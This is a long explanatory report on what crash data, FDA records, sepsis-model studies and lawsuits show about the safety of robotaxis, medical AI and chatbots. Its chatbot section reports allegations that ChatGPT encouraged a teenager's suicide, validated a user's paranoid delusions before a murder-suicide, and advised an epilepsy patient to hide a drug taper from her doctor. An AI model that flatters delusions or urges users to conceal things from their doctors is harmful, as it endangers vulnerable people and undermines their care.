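In January 2025 a Tesla travelling at about 98 mph hit a line of vehicles at a red light in San Francisco and killed a 27-year-old man. One of the vehicles was an empty, stationary Waymo, according to *Waymo Crash Data*, a law firm's web page. In September 2025 a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind as it was pulling into a parking lot. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider died in hospital. Understanding AI groups this with crashes in which the Waymo was giving way to someone. In August 2026 an SUV in Dallas struck a pedestrian, who was thrown into a Waymo and died (Ardary, 2026, *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*).

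The San Francisco and Dallas crashes each began with a human-driven vehicle speeding or hitting something. The motorcyclist's death is harder to assess from a short description, because a vehicle that slows or turns unexpectedly can contribute to a collision from behind. None of the three accounts describes a Waymo hitting someone who was crossing its path, as Uber's test car did in Tempe.

A fair comparison has to count all such deaths, because the human statistics also include drivers who did nothing wrong. RAND's rate of 1.09 is a poor benchmark, since it covers freeways and rural roads and counts people killed rather than vehicles involved. In the IIHS data, which are a closer match, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles, on non-freeway roads in the areas Teoh and colleagues studied.

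At that rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo had two publicly known fatal crashes before July 2026. The 95 percent interval for its rate runs from 0.09 to 2.7 per 100 million miles, which just includes the human rate of 2.2. A fleet with the human rate would have two or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 6 percent of the time, so the difference looks promising but could still be luck. Three fatal crashes in 400 million miles would be just enough to put the human rate outside the 95 percent interval.

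Waymo likewise says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report them separately. It argues that its cars eliminate speeding, drunk driving and distraction, which are leading causes of fatal crashes. That is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, although a robotaxi can still be hit by a human driver who is speeding.

### What other operators publish

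No American operator besides Waymo releases enough mileage data to calculate a comparable crash rate. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies must report crashes but not miles, so it is impossible to know how common crashes are among Waymo's rivals. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the current system was not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

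The rivals' crash reports vary in quality too. Understanding AI found that Tesla reported no injury crashes from its robotaxis between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, after two in July, but that the company redacts almost all the important information, including what happened. Over the same period, Zoox, another American operator, reported five injury crashes and May Mobility reported two. Several of these cars had safety drivers on board. Nobody can tell whether five is a good record without knowing how many miles the cars drove.

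China's Apollo Go said in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles. The Chinese government publishes no crash data, and Steven Shladover, a transport researcher at Berkeley, says its censors remove posts that show robotaxis crashing. In April 2026 the company's cars stopped all over Wuhan, some on freeways, apparently causing several crashes.

Without mileage data, researchers can still compare the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for all the companies that file federal reports. But this comparison can't show how often any company's cars crash, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every kind would have the same mix.

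Waymo's results are not good evidence of how safe other driverless cars are. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driverless system called Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track. It showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. Nobody was offering that system to the public as a taxi, but the results show that you can tell little about a car's safety from the fact that it is driverless.

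### Closed lanes and police hand signals

Waymo published its 271-million-mile results in 2026. Between 11 April and 18 May that year, 13 of its cars entered closed or active freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area, according to the AI Incident Database's *Waymo Driver* page. Waymo temporarily restricted freeway driving, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis. CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* that the software had repeatedly failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones.

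The problem recurred in early November, when three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A day later, another tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic on Highway 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents had involved no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also suspended freeway trips in other states.

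*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes two recalls that the company issued later that month, each of which appears to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes, in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. At the end of the month, Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways while it worked on a permanent repair. The other recall concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had corrected that software before it filed the notice.

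None of this contradicts the average 95 percent reduction in serious crashes, because the benchmark leaves out freeways, where the lane closures happened. For the same reason, the figure isn't evidence that Waymo's freeway service is safe.

The lack of injuries is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The rule of three applies roughly to incidents as well as to miles, so with no injuries in 11 incidents, the upper bound on the chance of injury per incident is about one in four. The 11 incidents therefore can't rule out a risk near that level, which would be terrible for the people who work on foot behind those barriers and expect the closure to keep traffic out.

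Even on streets that the average covers, a fleet can be much safer than human drivers and still have a defect that needs fixing. Suppose a software fault had caused one more serious crash. Waymo would have had four instead of three, and its advantage over human drivers would have fallen from 95 to 93 percent, a change hardly anyone would notice. But avoiding a collision in San Francisco does not protect a road worker in Burlingame. If engineers can remove the fault, that crash should be compared with what the same fleet would have done without it, and by that standard the crash was avoidable.

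American law similarly requires a manufacturer to recall vehicles with a safety defect, even if their overall crash record is excellent. Waymo has also issued recalls over behaviour such as driving past stopped school buses.

### How safe is safe enough?

People who argue about whether driverless cars are safe enough often disagree about the standard rather than the data.

A common standard is that the car should be safer than the average human driver. Waymo and the IIHS make this comparison, which shows whether there would be fewer injuries if the car replaced the driving that people do now. The average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, because they are on the road and cause injuries. Teoh and colleagues consider this a legitimate baseline, but caution that having fewer crashes than people doesn't by itself make a car "safe".

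A stricter standard compares the car with a careful driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for driverless cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". People expect the same of professionals such as bus drivers, whom they don't judge against an average that includes drunk drivers. This standard is hard to measure against because there is no crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. Police know roughly how many crashes involve drunk drivers, but nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive.

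Waymo therefore uses simulations to compare its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger. It also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how well the simulation captures what the other people would have done. The road data suggest that Waymo's cars would probably compare well with careful drivers even without the simulations. If careful drivers had half as many serious crashes as drivers in general, they would have had about 29 over the distance Waymo's cars drove, and Waymo had three.

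A third approach is to assess whether any unreasonable risk remains, without using a human benchmark. ISO 21448 follows this approach, as does Waymo's safety case, the structured argument it prepares before releasing a new version of its software. Engineers list the hazards, set a limit for each, and gather evidence that the car stays within it. Crash statistics are then used to check whether the process worked. Waymo says they are not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable.

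The freeway service failed this standard. After April, the company knew that its cars could miss a closure, which made this a known hazardous scenario in ISO's terms. The cars went back onto freeways and missed a closure again. Judging whether the repair was good enough required tests with cones, signs, flashing arrows and missing barriers, and a limit on how often a car may make a mistake. An average over city streets could not have settled the question.

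The weakness of this approach is that the company usually sets the limits, as with tolerable risk. Applying it too strictly could also keep a life-saving product off the road because of a small remaining danger. Waymo cites a RAND modelling study which found that releasing cars slightly better than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. That argument is persuasive when the choice is between a whole service and none, but regulators rarely face that choice. California closed its freeways to Waymo but left the city service running, which kept most of the measured benefit while removing the cars from where they were failing.

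The standards work best together. A comparison with human drivers can show whether the service as a whole should exist, and a review of each known hazard can show where it should not yet operate. On city streets, the evidence that Waymo is safer than human drivers is convincing for injuries and promising but incomplete for deaths. For freeways, no crash comparison has been published, and the fix for how Waymo's cars handle closed lanes was unfinished as of late November 2026.

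## What do the records show about AI in medical care?

Researchers can compare driverless cars with human drivers because police record crashes and someone records the miles driven. Hospitals keep no such records for AI. When software misses a tumour, the patient's record shows a late diagnosis, which can also happen when no software is used, and few companies publish how many scans their products analyse. Most of the evidence therefore comes from regulators' files and studies of single products.

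### How devices reach the American market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices by 5 December 2025. About 78 percent of them are for radiology, where they help produce, measure or interpret images.

The FDA has three main routes to market for medical devices. Premarket approval, the strictest, is for devices that could cause serious injury or illness if they fail. De Novo is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk, and 510(k) is for devices that resemble one already on sale. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. Of these, 668 came through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval.

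A company that uses the 510(k) route has to show "substantial equivalence" to an earlier device, called the predicate. It must do some testing but doesn't have to run a trial on patients. The predicate may have reached the market the same way, so small losses in performance can add up. Suppose a program detects 94 percent of brain haemorrhages, and reviewers treat a difference of up to two percentage points as equivalent. Five versions later, a program could detect only 84 percent, even though each version counted as equivalent to the one before. About a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) descend from devices that contained no AI.

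The larger gap is between how accurate the software is and how much it helps patients. A typical test compares the software's answers on stored scans with those of experts, so it doesn't measure whether patients get treatment sooner. The hospital program described earlier could get a perfect score on such a test, even though it moved urgent scans to the top of a worklist that the night shift never opened.

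The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for each device, but many summaries give little detail. Lin and colleagues found that 323 of the 691 summaries didn't state the study design. Only six reported a randomised trial, and three reported patient outcomes. The median sample size was 300 among the summaries that gave one. Even if a company followed 300 patients and none came to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1 percent, by the rule of three.

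Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, did the same for the whole list. They could link only 34 devices to a registered clinical trial, and 28 of those trials had diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure as their main endpoint. Three devices had a trial whose main endpoint was a patient outcome, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live independently.

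Three is probably an undercount. The researchers found trials through links in the FDA's summaries and published studies through automated searches for product names. They could have missed, for example, a trial that a university ran after the device went on sale. Some devices also don't need an outcome trial. If software only makes an MRI scan quicker, it may be enough to show that the images are as good as before. But even 30 would be only about 2 percent of the list. For nearly all of these devices, there is no public evidence of whether patients are better or worse off.

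### What recalls reveal

Researchers have also looked at which devices companies later recalled. A recall may be a repair or a software correction, so it doesn't always take a product off the market. It shows that somebody found a defect, but not that the defect hurt anyone.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices until August 2024. By then, companies had recalled 43 of them, including 7.8 percent of those without a clinical performance study (17 of 218) and 2.6 percent of those with one (13 of 505). The researchers couldn't tell whether the other 180 devices had such a study, and companies had recalled 7.2 percent of these.

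The threefold gap overstates the effect of a clinical study, because the two groups differ in other ways. Companies recalled 12.1 percent of devices that combined software with hardware but 2.1 percent of standalone software, and a scanner can have faults that have nothing to do with AI. Ren and colleagues used a statistical model to separate such factors. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9 percent without a clinical study and 3.7 percent with one. The 95 percent credible intervals, or ranges of plausible values under the model, were 1.6 to 16.8 percent without a study and 1.2 to 12.7 percent with one. These ranges overlap so much that their analysis is weak evidence that clinical testing prevents recalls.

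The researchers also sorted safety reports by type of problem. Problems of use, in which people didn't use the device as its maker expected, had the strongest association with recalls. Devices with such reports had an estimated 3.3 times the recall rate of other devices, with an interval from 0.97 to 10.7. This fits the idea that a device can be dangerous without malfunctioning, but it is unclear which led to which. Some of the reports were manufacturers' notices of corrective action, so the notice and the recall may sometimes have been the same event.

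An earlier study, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), found a clearer link between recalls and a lack of testing. Of the 950 devices it covered, 60 were involved in a total of 182 recalls. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95 percent interval, 1.6 to 4.7). The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls.

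About 43 percent of those recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Lee and colleagues suggest that the 510(k) process may overlook early failures. That is plausible, but the pattern may partly reflect how new some of the devices were. The researchers checked for recalls in November 2024. About one in nine of the AI devices had been cleared that year, so any recall of those devices had to be an early one. Still, 96.6 percent of the AI devices had no recall in their first year.

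The most reassuring figures come from Lin and colleagues, who studied 691 AI devices. The FDA had received 489 adverse-event reports about 36 of them, covering 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. This means 5.2 percent of the devices had adverse events, and 5.8 percent had recalls. Both shares were lower than earlier papers had found for non-AI devices cleared through 510(k).

However, those papers covered products such as surgical and implantable devices, which can hurt people in ways that scan-reading software can't. Failures of those products are also easier to notice, because a surgeon who removes a broken implant knows that it broke, while a radiologist who agrees with a program's wrong answer may never find out. Doctors and manufacturers are also known to under-report to the FDA's database. We therefore can't use the one reported death among 691 devices to estimate how many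 people AI has killed in hospitals, or to conclude that these devices are safer than others.

### A sepsis alarm and its threshold

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. About one in three people who die in American hospitals has it, and early antibiotics save lives. Epic Systems, which makes medical-record software for many of those hospitals, released a model in 2018 that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. When the risk reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, staff get an alert.

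Researchers at the University of Michigan checked Epic's sepsis model against 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, and published the results in 2021. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18 percent. Only 843 of the flagged stays involved sepsis. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67 percent.

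Staff would therefore have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. If they had reassessed patients at every alert to find sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would have needed 109 assessments per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

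Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the 843 patients whom the model caught. The other 183 had not received them in time, which is one for every 38 patients flagged. Among the patients the model missed, 60 percent got timely antibiotics and about 680 were treated late. Those delays would have happened without the model, but it could have made things worse if staff took the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient was well, or stopped paying attention after too many false alarms.

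Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). But raising the threshold can't reduce the number of missed cases, and the model already missed two thirds of sepsis cases at the low setting.

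Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, as with the emergency brake described earlier. How low both can be kept depends on how well the scores separate patients with sepsis from the rest. Statisticians measure this separation with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

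University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that much of the difference came from what each side counted as sepsis. Epic had used billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had recognised. In a later analysis, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model did no better than a coin toss when using only data from before patients had tests or treatment.

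These results don't describe the model now used at hospitals that have replaced it. Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses a different statistical method and can be trained on each hospital's own patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this version at Mass General Brigham, a group of Boston-area hospitals, where it ran silently so that its scores couldn't influence care. The figures for that test below are calculated from the published rates at a threshold of 9.

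| | Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | Version 2, Mass General Brigham, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits | 38,455 | 198,494 |
| Visits with sepsis | 2,552 | 5,832 |
| Visits flagged | 6,971 (18%) | about 42,000 (21%) |
| Sepsis cases caught | 843 (33%) | about 4,800 (82%) |
| Sepsis cases missed | 1,709 (67%) | about 1,000 (18%) |
| Visits flagged per true case | 8.3 | 8.7 |

The newer model caught 82 percent of cases instead of 33 percent, with almost the same number of flagged patients per true case. The two tests used different definitions of sepsis and different mixes of patients, so the real improvement may be somewhat smaller. Some of the model's accuracy still depends on doctors already suspecting sepsis. In the Boston test, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, a common first step when sepsis is suspected.

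*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by running both versions on the same patients, across 227,091 visits at four American health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the hospital, and the old one 0.65 to 0.84. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the old one.

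The score needed to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copies its neighbour's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff. The 60 percent figure excludes people who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model can't make reliable predictions for them. At Michigan they were 30 percent of all sepsis cases, so catching 60 percent of the rest means catching about 42 percent of the total.

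Epic said that 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the new version reduces deaths.

### The TruDi surgical navigation system

The most serious public allegations about an AI device concern TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 its distributor Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the system would use machine learning. The software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

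Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, an investigation published in February 2026, examined reports made to the FDA about TruDi. The FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in the roughly three years that TruDi was on the market without AI, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events after AI was added. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports, most of which alleged that the system had misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose. A surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

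Both stroke patients sued in Texas. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, had operated on one in June 2022 and the other in May 2023. One of the patients says in the suit that TruDi was "arguably safer" before the company added AI. The patient from the 2023 operation alleges that Acclarent accepted a target of only 80 percent accuracy for some of the new technology so that it could launch sooner. Reuters could not verify the allegations.

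Acclarent denies the allegations and says that it distributed the TruDi system but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between TruDi or its AI and any injury. According to Integra, the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use during an operation in which something went wrong. Both suits were continuing when Reuters published its investigation.

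The company is right about the limits of such reports. The FDA warns that they often lack detail, that several may describe the same incident, and that they can't be used alone to assign blame. Sinus surgery takes place close to the brain and major arteries, so a surgeon can cause these injuries with any navigation system or without one.

The increase in reports is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't settle the question either. Reports rose from eight in three years to 100 in four, or from about 2.7 a year to 25, roughly nine times as many. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation stayed about the same, but if they used it only twice as often, that number more than quadrupled. Reuters doesn't give the number of operations, so these reports have the same weakness as the crash reports of Waymo's rivals, which don't include mileage. Publicity about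 AI or the first injuries may also have made people more likely to file a report.

The system's logs and the patient's scans, if they survive, would be better evidence. Engineers could compare the position the system displayed with the place where the injury happened, then check whether the machine-learning software helped calculate that position. An error in the basic tracking would suggest that the device was dangerous but that its AI did not cause the injury. The documents that might show this are partly under court seal, so the claim that TruDi's AI injured people has not yet been proved or disproved.

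### Trials in which patients did better

AI can also prevent deaths that would otherwise occur, and a few products have been through the kind of trial that most devices lack.

The largest is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan, as is standard in much of Europe. In the other group, software scored each scan for risk. One radiologist read the low-risk scans, and two read the high-risk ones, on which the software had marked suspicious areas. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that screening with AI found 338 cancers, 29 percent more than the 262 found by standard screening, with 44 percent fewer readings by radiologists.

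Finding more cancers is useful only if those cancers would have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are found between screenings and tend to be more dangerous. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that there were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, a difference small enough to be chance. The trial shows convincingly that the AI-supported method was no worse than two radiologists and took much less work. The benefit to the women is less clear. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening or never caused harm. The trial has not shown an effect on deaths.

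Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues, writing in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, reported a trial in Taiwan that measured deaths. They tested software that reads electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and warns doctors when a patient has a high risk of dying. Among the 15,965 patients in the trial, 3.6 percent of those whose doctors received the warnings died within 90 days, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. The 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction in the death rate runs from 1 to 30 percent, so the true effect could be very small. The benefit was larger among patients the software had identified as high-risk, as one would expect if the warnings caused it.

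Even Epic's original sepsis model did well in a randomised trial. In 2019, Tarabichi and colleagues randomly assigned emergency patients at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, to normal sepsis care or to the same care with alerts from the model. Both doctors and pharmacists in the emergency department received the alerts. Among the 598 patients in the analysis, the median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them. Patients in the alert group also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, a median of 24.1 days compared with 22.5.

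The Cleveland trial was small and took place in one emergency department, and it doesn't invalidate the Michigan results. Michigan's researchers measured how well the model's scores identified patients with sepsis, while those in Cleveland measured what happened to patients when a pharmacist also saw the alert and could speed up the antibiotics. The model was mediocre, but it helped in Cleveland because someone was ready to act on its alerts, and without that even a more accurate model could fail.

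## Do chatbots put their users' lives at risk?

In Cleveland, a pharmacist could check an alert before it affected a patient. People who ask a chatbot for help at home often have only its answer to rely on, and some are ill, frightened or thinking about suicide.

The risk is hard to measure because a general chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, has no narrow purpose. People use the same product to plan dinner, check a rash and talk about wanting to die. Its users also include many people who were already in danger and may have turned to it because they were distressed.

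Some users will die soon after a conversation whatever the chatbot does. About nine people in 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025. At that rate, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year, or 1,400 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect. A death that follows a conversation therefore doesn't show that the conversation caused it. But if ChatGPT raised or lowered the rate by just 1 percent, there would be 720 more or fewer deaths a year, and nobody would notice the change in national statistics.

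### Encouragement of suicide

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the chatbot became his suicide coach and systematically isolated him from people he loved, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They also allege that it gave him information about methods, and that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but no one intervened.

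OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In its answer to the suit, the company argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk for years, and that he had broken its terms of use. Both accounts of the chat log could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one reply and undermine that advice in another.

OpenAI also attributed the death to "misuse". In safety engineering, however, suppliers have to plan for misuse they can predict. OpenAI trains its models to respond to suicidal users and estimates how many there are, so it foresees such conversations.

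No court has decided whether ChatGPT contributed to Raine's death. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped his parents' suit with 11 others in February, over their objection, and paused all 12 until a judge was assigned. In August that judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The families' cases were still before the court on 1 December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

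An earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, progressed further. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died in February 2024 after becoming attached to a character on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. Garcia alleged that the app drew him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship and that the character's last messages urged him to "come home". The company disputed her claims and argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech.

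In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the claims proceed. The judge also held that the app could count as a product under product liability law, as George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes. But a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish what caused Setzer's death.

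A trial might have examined that question, but in January 2026 Garcia settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and ABC 17 News reported that the terms were not immediately available. A settlement is not an admission that the chatbot caused a death, since companies settle for many reasons, including to limit costs and publicity.

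Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 more complaints filed against OpenAI on two days in October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. One of the private suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died after using ChatGPT.

The suits provide better evidence than the sparse reports about the TruDi surgical system, because chat logs record the software's output word for word. However, lawyers choose which excerpts to quote, and they choose clients with strong cases. Five of the eight cases that the plaintiffs originally asked to group together concerned deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). We can't tell from the number of suits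 how many people chatbots have harmed, or how many they have helped, since people who were helped have no reason to sue.

### Reinforcement of delusions

A chatbot that tends to agree with its users can be dangerous to someone who is losing touch with reality. Developers call this tendency sycophancy, and OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because of it.

The best-documented death is that of Suzanne Adams, who was not the chatbot's user. In August 2025 her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed the 83-year-old and then himself. He believed she was spying on him, and ChatGPT allegedly validated that belief. He had posted videos of his conversations with the chatbot online, so part of the record was public before anyone sued.

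Both estates have sued OpenAI. The state suit by the executor of Adams's estate is one of the 12 grouped in San Francisco. It alleges that ChatGPT convinced Soelberg he was a "warrior with divine purpose", according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Soelberg's estate sued in federal court, where OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause the case because of the parallel state proceedings. The judge refused in April 2026 and accused the company of having "repeatedly misstat[ed] the law", Courthouse News reported. That decision concerned which court should hear the case, and neither court has ruled on whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths. OpenAI called the killing heartbreaking and said it was improving how ChatGPT recognises signs of distress.

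Soelberg had a history of mental illness, and people with paranoid delusions sometimes kill relatives without having used a chatbot. To show that ChatGPT made a difference, the estates would need evidence that its replies made his beliefs firmer or more dangerous. The order of events in the full log could help. If he raised a suspicion once and ChatGPT kept returning to it, that would be stronger evidence than if he insisted on it for weeks and ChatGPT agreed.

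Hospital records suggest that there are more such cases than those that reach the courts. Danish researchers led by the psychiatrist Søren Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. In 2026 they reported that 38 patients had notes consistent with harm, most often worsening delusions. The study can't show how often chatbots cause harm, because clinicians don't routinely ask patients about them, and a patient's delusions may have been getting worse anyway.

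### Dangerous medical advice

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October, and EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) describes their complaint. Wan was taking 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day to prevent seizures. She worried that the drug affected her speech, and she wanted to be more fluent in job interviews after Amazon told her it was eliminating her role.

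Her parents allege that on 16 January GPT-4o produced a plan to reduce the dose to zero over about 25 days. Before a doctor's appointment on 29 January, ChatGPT allegedly advised her not to mention it. She declined a blood test that would have measured the drug, and the chatbot allegedly praised her decision. She died on or about 12 February. The medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. According to the complaint, her blood contained 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre, below the laboratory's stated range of 3 to 14.

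If the allegations are true, the most dangerous advice was to hide the plan from the patient's doctor. The plan's speed may have been a smaller problem, since the drug's official label calls for a reduction in stages over at least two weeks and the plan took 25 days. But even a gradual reduction can leave someone with no protection against seizures, so a doctor would want to know why the patient was stopping, consider another drug and watch for seizures.

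Wan's parents have to prove that ChatGPT changed what she did and that stopping the drug led to her death. About one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy dies suddenly in this way each year, including some who take their medication. The low drug level supports the second claim, but it can't show what she would have done without the chatbot.

A spokesman for OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that was no longer available. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, about a day after she died. Its retirement affects the risk to users now but has no bearing on whether it contributed to her death. No court has tested the allegations. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents also allege that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine without a licence.

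A chatbot can also harm someone who needs urgent care by reassuring them. A Florida pastor alleges in another suit that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness, so it has to treat medical questions as a normal use of its product.

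### How many users are in crisis?

OpenAI published the most detailed company figures in October 2025. It estimated the share of weekly users whose conversations showed particular signs of trouble.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent, stated explicitly | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
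| Possible heavy emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people may appear in more than one row. The figures are also sensitive to small errors in detection. If a detector wrongly flagged one in 1,000 users who were not suicidal, it would produce 800,000 false cases a week, two thirds of the number in the first row. OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and measure.

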